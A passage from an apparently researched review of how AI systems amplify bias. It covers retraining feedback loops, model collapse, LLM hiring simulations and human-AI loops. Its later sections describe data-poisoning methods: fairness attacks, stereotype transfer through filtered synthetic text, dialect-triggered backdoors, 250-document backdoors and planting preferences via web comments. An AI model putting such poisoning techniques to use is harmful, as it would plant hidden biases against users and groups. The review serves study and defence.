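| 0 (human data only) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

In the run with real openings, the changes followed existing stereotypes, as the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model visibly deteriorates. The first round supports this, since the gap rose by about three points while general knowledge hardly changed. The evidence from later rounds is less clear, because the largest gaps with real openings came after general knowledge had dropped by eight points or more. With whole texts, the gap returned to its starting level as the model was reduced to guessing. Results on other measures of bias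 were also mixed. With real openings, one score doubled over the five rounds, but the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over their counterparts fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

Restarting from the original model in each round mostly removed the increase for Roe and colleagues, but it did not in this experiment. The gap ended at 17.9 with real openings and 18.9 with whole texts. Much of the increase came in the first round, which looks more like one-step amplification than a feedback loop that keeps widening the gap.

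### Losing rare content, and keeping old data

The decline in general knowledge is a sign of model collapse, the deterioration of models that train repeatedly on their own output. One cause is that rare content can disappear by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare dialect, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the dialect, in which case later models trained only on such output cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated collapse in OPT-125M, a small language model. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general pattern as common content crowding out rare content.

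Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that a developer can prevent collapse by keeping the original human data and adding each new batch of model output to it. Shumailov's result applies when new output replaces the old data.

Keeping old data does less to limit a consistent bias than to limit random errors. Suppose every batch has the same size and every model exaggerates the bias in its data by δ. If each batch replaces the last, ten rounds add 10δ to the bias in the data. If the developer keeps everything, the new batch is half of the data in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third, so ten rounds add only about 2δ. The total still grows without limit, though more and more slowly. Random errors fade out under this scheme because they partly cancel, but errors in the same direction add up, so stopping the growth takes new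 human data in every round, as in Taori and Hashimoto's formula.

### Fairness and political lean over generations

Collapse can remove a group of people from the data altogether. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of image generators, each trained on pictures from the one before. They ran these alongside a chain of classifiers, each trained on its predecessor's labels. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the classifiers predicted whether a face would be rated attractive. The minority gender's share of the generated faces fell to 0%, and the classifiers' accuracy fell by 15%. The pictures were also no longer useful as training data within five generations, so a developer who checked the results against real photographs would have noticed.

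A developer who checked only against recent data might not notice the decline. In a chain made up only of classifiers, each model agreed almost perfectly with its predecessor's labels and had almost the same error rates across groups. The decline was visible only when the models were compared with the original data.

Which group loses out is hard to predict. In one chain of models that generated coloured handwritten digits, all the digits drifted towards a shape like an 8, which happened to belong to the favoured class, but both colour groups remained. When models were trained on another set of faces, the images deteriorated but the balance between groups held. Using real data for half of each training set greatly slowed the collapse.

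Wang, Wu and colleagues measured political lean instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and then trained ten more generations, each on articles written by the previous one. They used a separate classifier to label each article's lean. GPT-2 leaned right even before fine-tuning, with 46.8% of its articles classified as right-leaning. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation.

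These figures warrant caution. GPT-2 generated text without any randomness in its choice of words, the kind of set-up that Taori and Hashimoto had found unstable. Even the first generation's sample article repeats whole sentences over and over, and by the tenth generation the text is largely incoherent. The classifier was trained on ordinary news stories, so its classifications of such text may not mean much.

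Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested three remedies. Overfitting delayed the drift but did not stop it, and it made the writing worse. Mixing in 10% of the real articles in each round reduced the right-leaning share in the tenth generation to 41.9%, and keeping all earlier data reduced it to 42.7%.

The team then repeated the experiment using only centrist articles. Mixing in human-written articles again prevented collapse, but the share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The team counts this as a failure to stop amplification, and the bias did grow from round to round. But all the human-written articles in this run came from centrist outlets, so the model was moving towards the bias of those articles and never became more centrist than they were. Mixing in old human data keeps a model close to the bias of that data, which helps only if that bias is acceptable.

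Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that bias amplification and collapse have different mechanisms, because they involve different neurons. Changes in 3,243 of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in bias, and changes in 1,033 correlated with changes in writing quality. The two sets shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 363 expected by chance if they were unrelated. This suggests two largely unrelated processes, but the correlations don't show that any neuron causes bias amplification or collapse.

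### Generated images

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) found no consistent harmful loop, although they had expected one. They took about 2.8 million captioned photographs and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of them with pictures that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made from the same captions. They then trained a model that matches pictures to text. As the share of generated pictures rose, the gap in the model's accuracy between age groups widened, one gap between men and women narrowed, and one between people with lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of the results showed no clear trend.

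When the test was repeated with two captioning programs, a measure of skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one and ended at its starting value in the other.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original photographs were already heavily skewed toward lighter-skinned people, by about ten to one in the set they checked, so generated pictures with a similar skew would change little. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in groups, which may have hidden the features a model would need to learn a bias about age or gender, though better generators may not have that flaw. The original captions also fixed what each picture was about, which limited how far the content could drift. The experiment had only one replacement step, so it gives little evidence about what happens over many rounds.

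Some feedback loops shift a model's output without any retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), one model generated a picture, another described it, and the description became the prompt for the next picture. The people in the pictures tended to become younger, and more of them appeared to be women in pictures of emotions and of sport. The shift in pictures of sport runs against the usual stereotype.

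### Why the results differ

The results depend a good deal on both the supply of human data and how the model chooses its output. In Taori and Hashimoto's text experiment, the same model with the same data was fairly stable with random sampling and unstable without it. According to *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), the settings used to produce an image can also raise or lower an image generator's bias, even without retraining. Two laboratories could therefore get opposite results from the same model and data.

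The initial level of bias matters too. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had a small Google model, Gemma-2-2b, write new instructions based on its own earlier ones for three rounds, without retraining it. They started with three sets of 50 prompts, each with a different level of gender bias. On a measure that compares meanings, bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 in the lowest set, but fell from 0.180 to 0.134 in the middle set and from 0.273 to 0.203 in the highest. The researchers interpret this as movement towards a level typical of the model, so that bias grows if it starts below that level and shrinks if it starts above it. The evidence is thin, since they tested only one model for three rounds. A count of stereotyped word pairs also gave a different result, rising in two of the three sets and staying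 level in the third.

Filtering has had mixed effects. When Kattamuri and colleagues removed strongly stereotyped instructions, a score for how strongly a simple classifier favoured one gender fell from 0.424 to 0.241 for the least biased set but rose from 0.140 to 0.278 for the middle set. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each gendered instruction worked much better, with scores of 0.005 and 0.009. Wyllie and colleagues tried a similar approach, making the numbers from each group in every training batch as nearly equal as they could. In their chains of classifiers, this reduced disparities on three of four datasets. It did not help on the fourth because the generator produced too few faces from most racial groups to fill the quotas.

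### How closely the experiments resemble commercial training

The most dramatic results come from loops in which model output replaces human data. A commercial developer has little reason to replace the human text it already owns. Taori and Hashimoto's loop is closer to training on web pages, where people keep adding new material. But it assumes that models produce a fixed share of the new data and that all of their output ends up online. In reality, the share can grow quickly when a product such as ChatGPT becomes popular, and people tend to post the outputs they like, which could strengthen or weaken a bias.

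The experiments are also tiny by commercial standards. Proskurina and colleagues' biographies contain about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and Roe and colleagues often used fewer than a hundred examples per round. When Roe and colleagues used up to 1,000 examples, traits became more persistent but did not grow. Even that is many orders of magnitude less text than is used in pre-training. None of these experiments follows a bias through a company's successive releases.

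Developers also train on model output deliberately. Roe and colleagues report that fine-tuning on text written by models is increasingly common. In the preference stage of post-training, earlier models often write the answers to be compared or pick the better one. Companies may also update a released model with fresh preferences from its users. The experiment with continual preference training imitates this practice in a simplified form, and traits grew most reliably there. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many preference rounds build on one another and watching for traits that people rate highly but developers do not want, such as exaggerated cheerfulness. They have not yet tested whether mixing in a fixed set of carefully chosen examples would stop traits from growing.

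## Experiments in which models and people learn from their own decisions

A language model can learn from its own decisions without retraining, because it reads the conversation so far before each answer. If the conversation records whom the model hired and how they did, that record can influence whom it hires next, and that choice determines what the record will show. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this loop can create a bias between groups that do not differ. It did, and the bias was stronger in the models than in people who played the same game.

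### A hiring game with invented groups

Each model played a hiring consultant in an invented town, whose residents came from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The town had 20 jobs of four kinds, which psychologists distinguish by the warmth and competence that people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers only on competence, childcare aides only on warmth, and janitors on neither. The game had 40 rounds, each with three steps:

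1. A job opens, and one new applicant from each village applies.
2. The model picks one of the four, knowing only their villages.
3. The model learns whether that person succeeded and earns a point if so.

Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, though this was not in the instructions. Wu and colleagues ran the game 30 times with each model.

They measured stratification, the sorting of groups into different kinds of job, using the entropy of each group's hires. Entropy measures how evenly the hires are spread over the four kinds of job, from 0 if all are in one kind to 2 if the spread is perfectly even. The stratification index is 2 minus the groups' average entropy, so it runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (every group confined to one kind of job). The last column of the table gives an example of how a group's hires could be divided to produce each score.

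| Who chose | Stratification index | Example of a group's hires across the four kinds of job |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% |
| People | 0.84 | 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 | 85%, 15%, 0%, 0% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 97.5%, 2.5%, 0%, 0% |

Random assignment scores above 0 because each group gets only about ten hires, which rarely divide evenly. The models also sorted people when the scenario changed and there were no points to earn. Their scores averaged 1.13 when placing refugees in Canadian cities and 1.26 when assigning conscripts to army branches.

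### How one result becomes a rule

The game comes from *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025), a study of 1,310 people. The human score in the table comes from 200 of them. In the researchers' example, a manager hires someone from the "blue" group as a garbage collector, and the hire works out. The manager then tries another blue applicant as a doctor, who happens to be one of the few who fail. When a job for a vet opens, the manager remembers the doctor, since the jobs are similar, and picks someone from the "yellow" group, who does well. From then on, blue applicants tend to get the low-status jobs, and the manager never finds out how they would have done as vets. In a comparison condition, participants watched the mayor choose at random, and the effect disappeared.

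The earlier paper *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) shows the arithmetic in a simpler game without different jobs. A simulated player starts with no opinion, so it expects each group to succeed 50% of the time. One success raises its estimate for that group to 67%, and a second raises it to 75%. If the first attempt fails, the estimate drops to 33%. Estimates for untried groups stay at 50%, although every group's true success rate is 90%. The group the player favours usually keeps succeeding, so the player has little reason to try the others and continues to underrate them.

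When the groups really differed, with success rates from 10% to 90%, the same strategy found the best group and estimated most of the rates accurately. The strategy is therefore reasonable, but the player stops exploring once it has a good enough option, like the employer who learns only about the people it hires. If all the options are equally good, early luck then looks like a difference between groups.

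### Evidence that the models learned the bias during the game

The jobs each village ended up in varied from run to run, so a village that supplied the doctors in one game might supply the janitors in the next. This suggests that the bias did not simply come from the models' training data, because then the same village should have ended up in the same jobs every time.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models to fill one vacancy at a time, with no earlier results to learn from. Over 400 choices per model, the stratification index was between 0.03 and 0.23. The team notes that these scores are below the 0.25 for random assignment, but that figure comes from games of only 40 hires. Chance alone would give about 0.02 over 400 choices, so a few models may have started with a slight bias, though one far too weak to explain scores above 1.

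With real ethnic labels, the results were similar but had a different cause. The applicants were now White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the jobs were ones that Americans stereotypically associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 1.21 and 1.52, but the pattern varied much less between runs because the models were mostly repeating existing stereotypes. Distinguishing the two causes required more than one run of the game.

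### Newer models did worse

Wu and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-R1. They also tested older or smaller models from several of the same families, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The newer and larger models generally stratified more.

On BBQ, a standard test of social bias, more advanced models instead did better. BBQ asks separate questions about familiar groups and checks whether a model falls back on a stereotype. A model can learn to avoid stereotyped answers and still jump to conclusions about the Tufa, because no BBQ question depends on the results of the model's earlier decisions. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models are quicker to draw inferences from past results. That helps with most tasks, but in their experiment the early results were mostly luck.

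All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the paper's July 2026 revision adds no newer ones, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

### What reduced the sorting

Asking the models to reason aloud before choosing did little to reduce the sorting in the standard game. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, also did little. Telling the models to be fair, or describing the town as one that values diversity, sometimes reduced the sorting, but only slightly.

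Changing the game had more effect. When the success rate was only 10%, most models explored more, because no group looked like a safe choice for long. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 0.31 with reasoning aloud and 1.23 without it. GPT-4o did best at this success rate, but its score rose again to 0.82, or 0.60 with reasoning, when each job had a more realistic rate, ranging from 6% to 87%.

Information about the applicants helped too. In the refugee version, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42, although neither has much to do with settling in a new city. Even with age and education, the index was still around 0.7 for Gemini and Claude.

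The best remedy was a bonus for variety. For each hire, the model earned an extra

1 ÷ (1 + number of earlier hires from that group in that kind of job).

The first Tufa in a caring profession therefore earned a full extra point, the second earned half a point, and the third earned a third of a point. If each kind of job came up ten times, complete segregation would earn about 12 bonus points over the game, and an even spread would earn about 27. With this bonus, almost all the models except Gemini scored lower than both random assignment and people offered the same bonus.

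This remedy directly rewards the outcome that the index measures. Its success shows that models respond to a clear incentive, but not that they have learned that the groups are equal. The bonus can also do harm if the groups differ. In a version where each group really was suited to one kind of job, it lowered the number of successful hires.

Wu and colleagues also tested smaller real differences, with each group succeeding 90% of the time in its best kind of job and 75% in its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Doubling the number of rounds did not help. The team attributes this to too little exploration, but 40 hires spread over 16 combinations of group and job type average only 2.5 each, too few to reliably tell 90% from 75%. Still, the models' sorting was a poor guide to which groups were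 best at which jobs.

### An office staffed by AI agents

In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, Guo and Xu (2026) simulated a workplace in which several copies of a language model worked together. These agents had numbers instead of names. In each round, every agent got a random task and had an 80% chance of succeeding, whatever the task. The system announced the results, and the agents discussed them in private chats, small groups and messages to everyone. At the end, they assessed which jobs suited each colleague. Some experiments then added a "boss", another agent that assigned tasks based on what had happened so far.

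The random version serves as a comparison without a feedback loop, because the agents' opinions don't affect who gets which task. The agents still formed opinions of one another. One index, which rises as an agent's colleagues associate it with a single kind of job, averaged about 0.7 in the random version and about 0.9 with a boss, and the gap tended to widen over more rounds. If the index covers the four kinds of job, the leading kind accounted for about half of the associations without a boss and about two-thirds with one. Agreement among the agents was also higher with a boss, at 0.6–0.8 compared with 0.3–0.5, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

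Guo and Xu also had a language model read the logs and judge whether stereotypes had formed. It found them in 98% to 100% of experiments, with or without a boss. These rates are so close to the maximum that they can't show whether hierarchy made stereotyping worse.

"Stereotype" is also too strong a word for these results, because the agents were judging individual colleagues whose records they had seen. That is closer to forming a reputation than to prejudice against a group. Asking which jobs suit a colleague also encourages an answer even when nothing distinguishes the colleagues. The experiment is better evidence that a manager's choices can entrench an undeserved reputation than that they create stereotypes.

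### When people learn from a biased AI

People can also be part of the loop. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main task, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

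In an experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 50 people each judged 100 sets of faces and answered "more sad" slightly too often. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" even more often than the people had. Fifty new people then did the same task. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change their mind. For comparison, the researchers repeated the whole procedure with people in place of the network.

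| Stage | Share of "more sad" answers, with AI | Share of "more sad" answers, people only |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 people | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| AI or people who learned from those answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New participants who saw the second stage's answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The last row includes only the answers that participants gave before seeing the other answer, so it measures what they had learned rather than whether they copied. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last with the AI, but showed no clear change with other people.

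The difference came partly from the AI's stronger bias and partly from participants' belief that the answers came from an AI. When participants were told that the AI's answers came from a person, the share in the last block reached only 55.3%. When they were told that other people's answers came from an AI, it still reached 54.6%.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were unreliable as well as biased, matching the truth only 63% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same small bias, it answered "more sad" every time. It gave the more common answer, as did the model that could not tell nurses and doctors apart. Amplification of this kind should therefore be worst where human judgements are inconsistent.

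In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and learned from three simple AI programs. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points and one made random errors. With the correct program, the participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their estimates rose by about two points, and by about five in a longer follow-up. The participants believed that the correct program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had affected them equally.

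The last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, the image generator from the retraining experiments. Of the pictures it generated of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at some of the pictures and repeated the task. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell slightly, from 28% to 27%.

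Glickman and Sharot repeated several of these findings in follow-up studies. They did not test how long the effects last or train a second AI on the answers of people who had learned from the first. They therefore followed the bias from people to AI and back to people, but not around the loop again. Their description of small errors snowballing into large ones goes beyond what they measured.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that biased AI advice shapes human decisions, which then enter the next model's training data, so that bias compounds with each generation. As evidence for the effect on people, they cite 2025 hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues, in which people working with a moderately biased AI matched its racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Matching a bias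 passes it on without enlarging it, so bias would compound this way only if the next model exaggerated what it learned. In the retraining experiments of Roe and colleagues, however, traits usually faded or stayed the same.

### How far this applies to real workplaces

In the hiring game, the model receives immediate feedback on whether each person succeeded. A real employer may need months to find out, and a program that only screens CVs may never receive the result. Without that information, the loop in the game can't start. The loop is more plausible for an AI agent that keeps a memory of past hires and their performance reviews, especially if the records are short and mention little besides a person's background.

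The harm also depends on whether different systems favour the same groups. If a thousand employers each used a separate assistant that learned from its own hires, the results with invented groups suggest that the assistants would favour different groups for the same job. That would be unfair to individual applicants but would not shut any one group out of a profession. The risk is greater if the assistants share a memory, so that one chance result early on affects every employer, or if they start from the same stereotypes, as the models did with real ethnic labels.

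The face and dot tasks are further from office work. Participants saw each display for a second or less and had little other information, whereas a recruiter can reread a CV and interview the candidate. Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiments are closer to a recruiter's work, and they suggest that the extra information does not necessarily protect people from a biased recommendation. Audits of deployed hiring tools, such as one that Stanford University (2026) reported, can show whether a tool treats groups differently, but researchers would also need to follow its decisions over time to trace the difference to a feedback loop.

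## Experiments that attack training data and user feedback to make a model more biased

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data, or rate its answers, can try to make it biased. Researchers have tried this in the laboratory on programs that judge loan applicants and defendants, on language models, and on imitations of the feedback systems behind chatbots. Many of the attacks worked, some with only a few hundred examples. However, the strongest attacks on the simpler programs also noticeably reduced their accuracy, and few of the experiments tested whether a feedback loop amplifies the bias an attacker introduces.

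### Changing who suffers from the mistakes

Most research on data poisoning concerns attackers who want a model to make more mistakes. An attack on fairness instead tries to change which people those mistakes affect. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 10 of 100 creditworthy women and 10 of 100 creditworthy men. If an attacker gets it to refuse 19 of the women and one of the men, it still makes 20 mistakes. A developer who checks only overall accuracy would miss this change, but comparing error rates between groups would reveal it.

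Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, developed an early attack of this kind. They measured disparity with the ratio

D = P(favourable decision, disadvantaged group) ÷ P(favourable decision, advantaged group).

Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, D should be at least 0.8. The attacker wants it as low as possible. Solans and colleagues' algorithm flips the labels of real records, then gradually adjusts the records so that a model trained on them favours the advantaged group more.

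In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker knows both the model and its training data. In the weaker version, the attacker has only similar data and designs the attack on a substitute model. The team tested both on artificial data and on the records of 6,167 offenders from Broward County, Florida, which researchers often use to study COMPAS. Both versions increased the disparity between groups and had a smaller effect on accuracy. But once the poisoned records exceeded about 20%, the weaker version became erratic and accuracy dropped sharply, so a developer could easily have detected it. A conventional attack on accuracy affected fairness far less. On the artificial data, the attack did more harm when the groups already differed more.

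*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) added two methods. The influence attack maximises a weighted sum of the model's errors and the link between a person's group and the model's decision, so the attacker can choose how much to harm accuracy and fairness. The anchoring attack doesn't need the detailed calculations on the model that the influence attack requires. It adds false records that have the same group as real ones and similar features, but the opposite outcome. In both attacks, the researchers kept the false records within the range that an anomaly detector would accept.

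They tested the attacks on the Florida records, German credit data and a survey of drug use, measuring disparity by gender. The influence attack increased disparity the most. The anchoring attack was subtler and usually reduced accuracy less.

### How well these attacks stay hidden

*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) gives exact figures for the anchoring attack and for a stronger new attack, which pushes a model towards deciding by gender alone. The attacker repeatedly trains a substitute model, finds people whose predicted outcomes do not yet follow their gender, and adds copies of their records with the outcome changed to match their gender. This requires the training data but not the real model. Chan and Tong prove that enough poisoned records will always make one simple type of classifier decide by gender alone.

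The table shows some of the results when the attacker added as many records as the dataset already had. The gap is the difference between men and women in the rate of correct favourable decisions or in the rate of wrong favourable decisions, whichever difference is larger.

| Attack | Data and type of model | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Tong's | Average of 12 combinations | −27 | +67 |
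| Chan and Tong's | Drug use, logistic regression | −24 | +83 |
| Chan and Tong's | Florida, nearest neighbours | −4 | +16 |
| Anchoring | Florida, logistic regression | −0.3 | +34 |
| Anchoring | Florida, decision tree | −1.3 | −5 |

Most developers would notice the 27-point drop in accuracy caused by Chan and Tong's attack, though the two call it stealthy. An attacker can't make a model both extremely unfair and highly accurate on these datasets. Chan and Tong's statistics show that a model that decided by gender alone would be right for only 51% to 62% of the people in them.

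The anchoring attack on logistic regression comes much closer to a hidden attack, since the gap grew by 34 points while accuracy barely changed. But half of the final training data was fake, and the same attack failed against a decision tree. An outsider could rarely supply half of a bank's records, although a dishonest employee or data supplier might. None of the three studies tested a defence. The simplest defence is to compare error rates between groups before using a model, which would expose the large gaps in the table.

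### Stereotypes hidden in harmless text

Earlier research had found that a language model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits, even from text that has nothing to do with them, such as lists of numbers. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested whether an attacker could use this to plant a stereotype. Their experiment had three stages:

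1. They weakened the safety training of a "teacher" model and told it to assume a stereotype, for example that men are naturally better leaders.
2. The teacher wrote stories, computer code and solutions to maths problems. Filters removed every text that mentioned the group or hinted at it.
3. They trained an ordinary "student" model on the remaining texts, with at most 3,700 stories or maths solutions per student.

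They then gave the students questions from BBQ, the test of social bias, for which the correct answer was always "unknown". Their bias score rises when a model picks a stereotyped answer instead. The score rose by an average of 14 points across four stereotypes and three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Stories had the largest effect, raising it by an average of 16 to 25 points depending on the model. Code raised it by 8 points on average, and maths had almost no effect, probably because a correct solution leaves little freedom in what to write. These averages mostly use the stage of training when bias was highest, so they overstate what a developer would typically see.

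The bias was also specific to certain groups. In one model trained on stories, the score for Muslims rose by 32 points, while the average for other religions fell by 3. In free writing, the share of biased answers about poor people rose from 19% to 80%.

Cho and colleagues attribute this to small differences that add up over thousands of stories, each slightly more likely to come from a model that holds the stereotype than from one that doesn't. When they told the teacher to assume the opposite, for example that poor people are diligent, the share of answers with that lean rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points. They take this as evidence that the attack can add a new bias, but the smaller effect suggests that it mostly strengthens stereotypes the student had already learned in pre-training. Solans and colleagues' attack also did more harm where the groups already differed.

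Two results point to possible defences. The attack was much weaker when teacher and student came from different model families. Bias rose by 7 points instead of 19 in Mistral-7B and fell slightly in OLMo-2-7B. Cho and colleagues also built a screening test, which checks whether the texts become more likely when a model is first given the stereotype, and compares this with the effect of 20 neutral sentences of the same form. The test flagged 15 of 24 poisoned datasets and none of 12 clean ones. It caught all six datasets directed against Muslims but only one of the six about men as leaders. A developer also has to guess which stereotype to test for.

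They also report that the attack changed scores on three standard ability tests by only about 0.1 percentage points, so these tests would not reveal it. Those figures look doubtful, because one of the tests has fewer than 1,000 programming problems. A single extra mistake should lower the score by at least 0.1 points, yet some of the reported changes are 0.03 or 0.04. If the figures are really fractions rather than percentage points, one model lost 12 points on a science exam, which a developer could well notice.

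### Dialect as a trigger

An attacker can also make a bias appear only for certain users. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with a few poisoned examples, each pairing a request in African American English with a toxic, stereotyped answer. When about 40 of the 4,000 examples (1%) were poisoned, the smaller model became markedly more toxic in response to requests in that dialect, but its toxicity hardly changed for the same requests in standard English. The effect was stronger in the larger model.

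A tester who wrote only in standard English would miss this bias, so repeating safety tests in several dialects is a natural check. All the poisoned requests were in African American English, and the models learned to respond to that dialect. Without a comparison with another dialect, the result does not show whether models are easier to turn against speakers of African American English than against others, or whether existing prejudice made the attack easier.

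### How many documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that it takes about as many bad documents to poison a large model as a small one, even though large models train on more text, sometimes trillions of words. Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models are harder to poison. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

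Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish through the training data, to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

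The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the team used a trigger to make models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An earlier fine-tuning study, *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), found instead that a larger model needed a larger share of poisoned data, with 3% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The number of poisoned examples needed may therefore not be constant for every kind of attack.

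Souly and colleagues did not test bias, and 250 documents may not be enough to create one. Ordinary text never contains the trigger phrase, so the clean data include no examples that would train the model to respond differently to it. But they do include a vast number of sentences about women or Muslims, many of which would work against a planted stereotype. The team also found that a second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly weakened with further training on clean text. They did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive post-training.

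### A preference planted in pre-training

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested an attack closer to bias. They trained models on web text that included short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. The attack used no trigger. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence praising the rival. An unpoisoned model did so a little over half the time.

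Graf and colleagues report the amount of poisoned text as a share of the training text. Converting that share to a token count shows whether the absolute amount matters here too. The last two columns show the change from an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned text (tokens) | Change after pre-training (points) | Change after clean fine-tuning (points) |
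|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

Similar amounts of poisoned text had similar effects on both models, although the larger one read 11 times as much clean text. This suggests that Souly and colleagues' finding also holds, at least roughly, for a simple preference. But each experiment repeated the same 40 short passages many times, roughly a hundred for the smaller amounts in the table and over a thousand for the larger ones. People also write far less about whether Citroën is better than Renault than about men and women, so the clean text would contain more to counteract a social stereotype.

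The last column shows the effect of fine-tuning on clean examples, a defence that developers already use for other reasons. It removed most of the preference and worked better in larger models. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, it reduced the preference from between 11 and 19 points to between 2 and 3. Passages without question-and-answer labels are harder to filter out, but fine-tuning left no measurable preference from them in that model.

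Graf and colleagues also examined whether an outsider could get such text into the training data by posting comments on websites. They inserted comments into stored copies of web pages, rather than posting on real sites, and ran the pages through filters that one developer had published. About 0.13% of pages in a typical web collection would accept a comment and reach the training data with it intact. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones through. That is feasible with automated tools, but anti-spam systems, which the simulation left out, might stop many of the attempts.

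Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. The rewriting model treats a false claim in plain language like any other content. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from a page's main text, but have not measured how well this would work.

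### Ratings that change a shared chatbot

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can manipulate a model by clicking "thumbs up", even though users cannot write training examples directly and each rating is one among many. The simulated attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true answer and a false one, then approves the false one whenever it comes up. The developer later trains the model on these ratings together with everyone else's.

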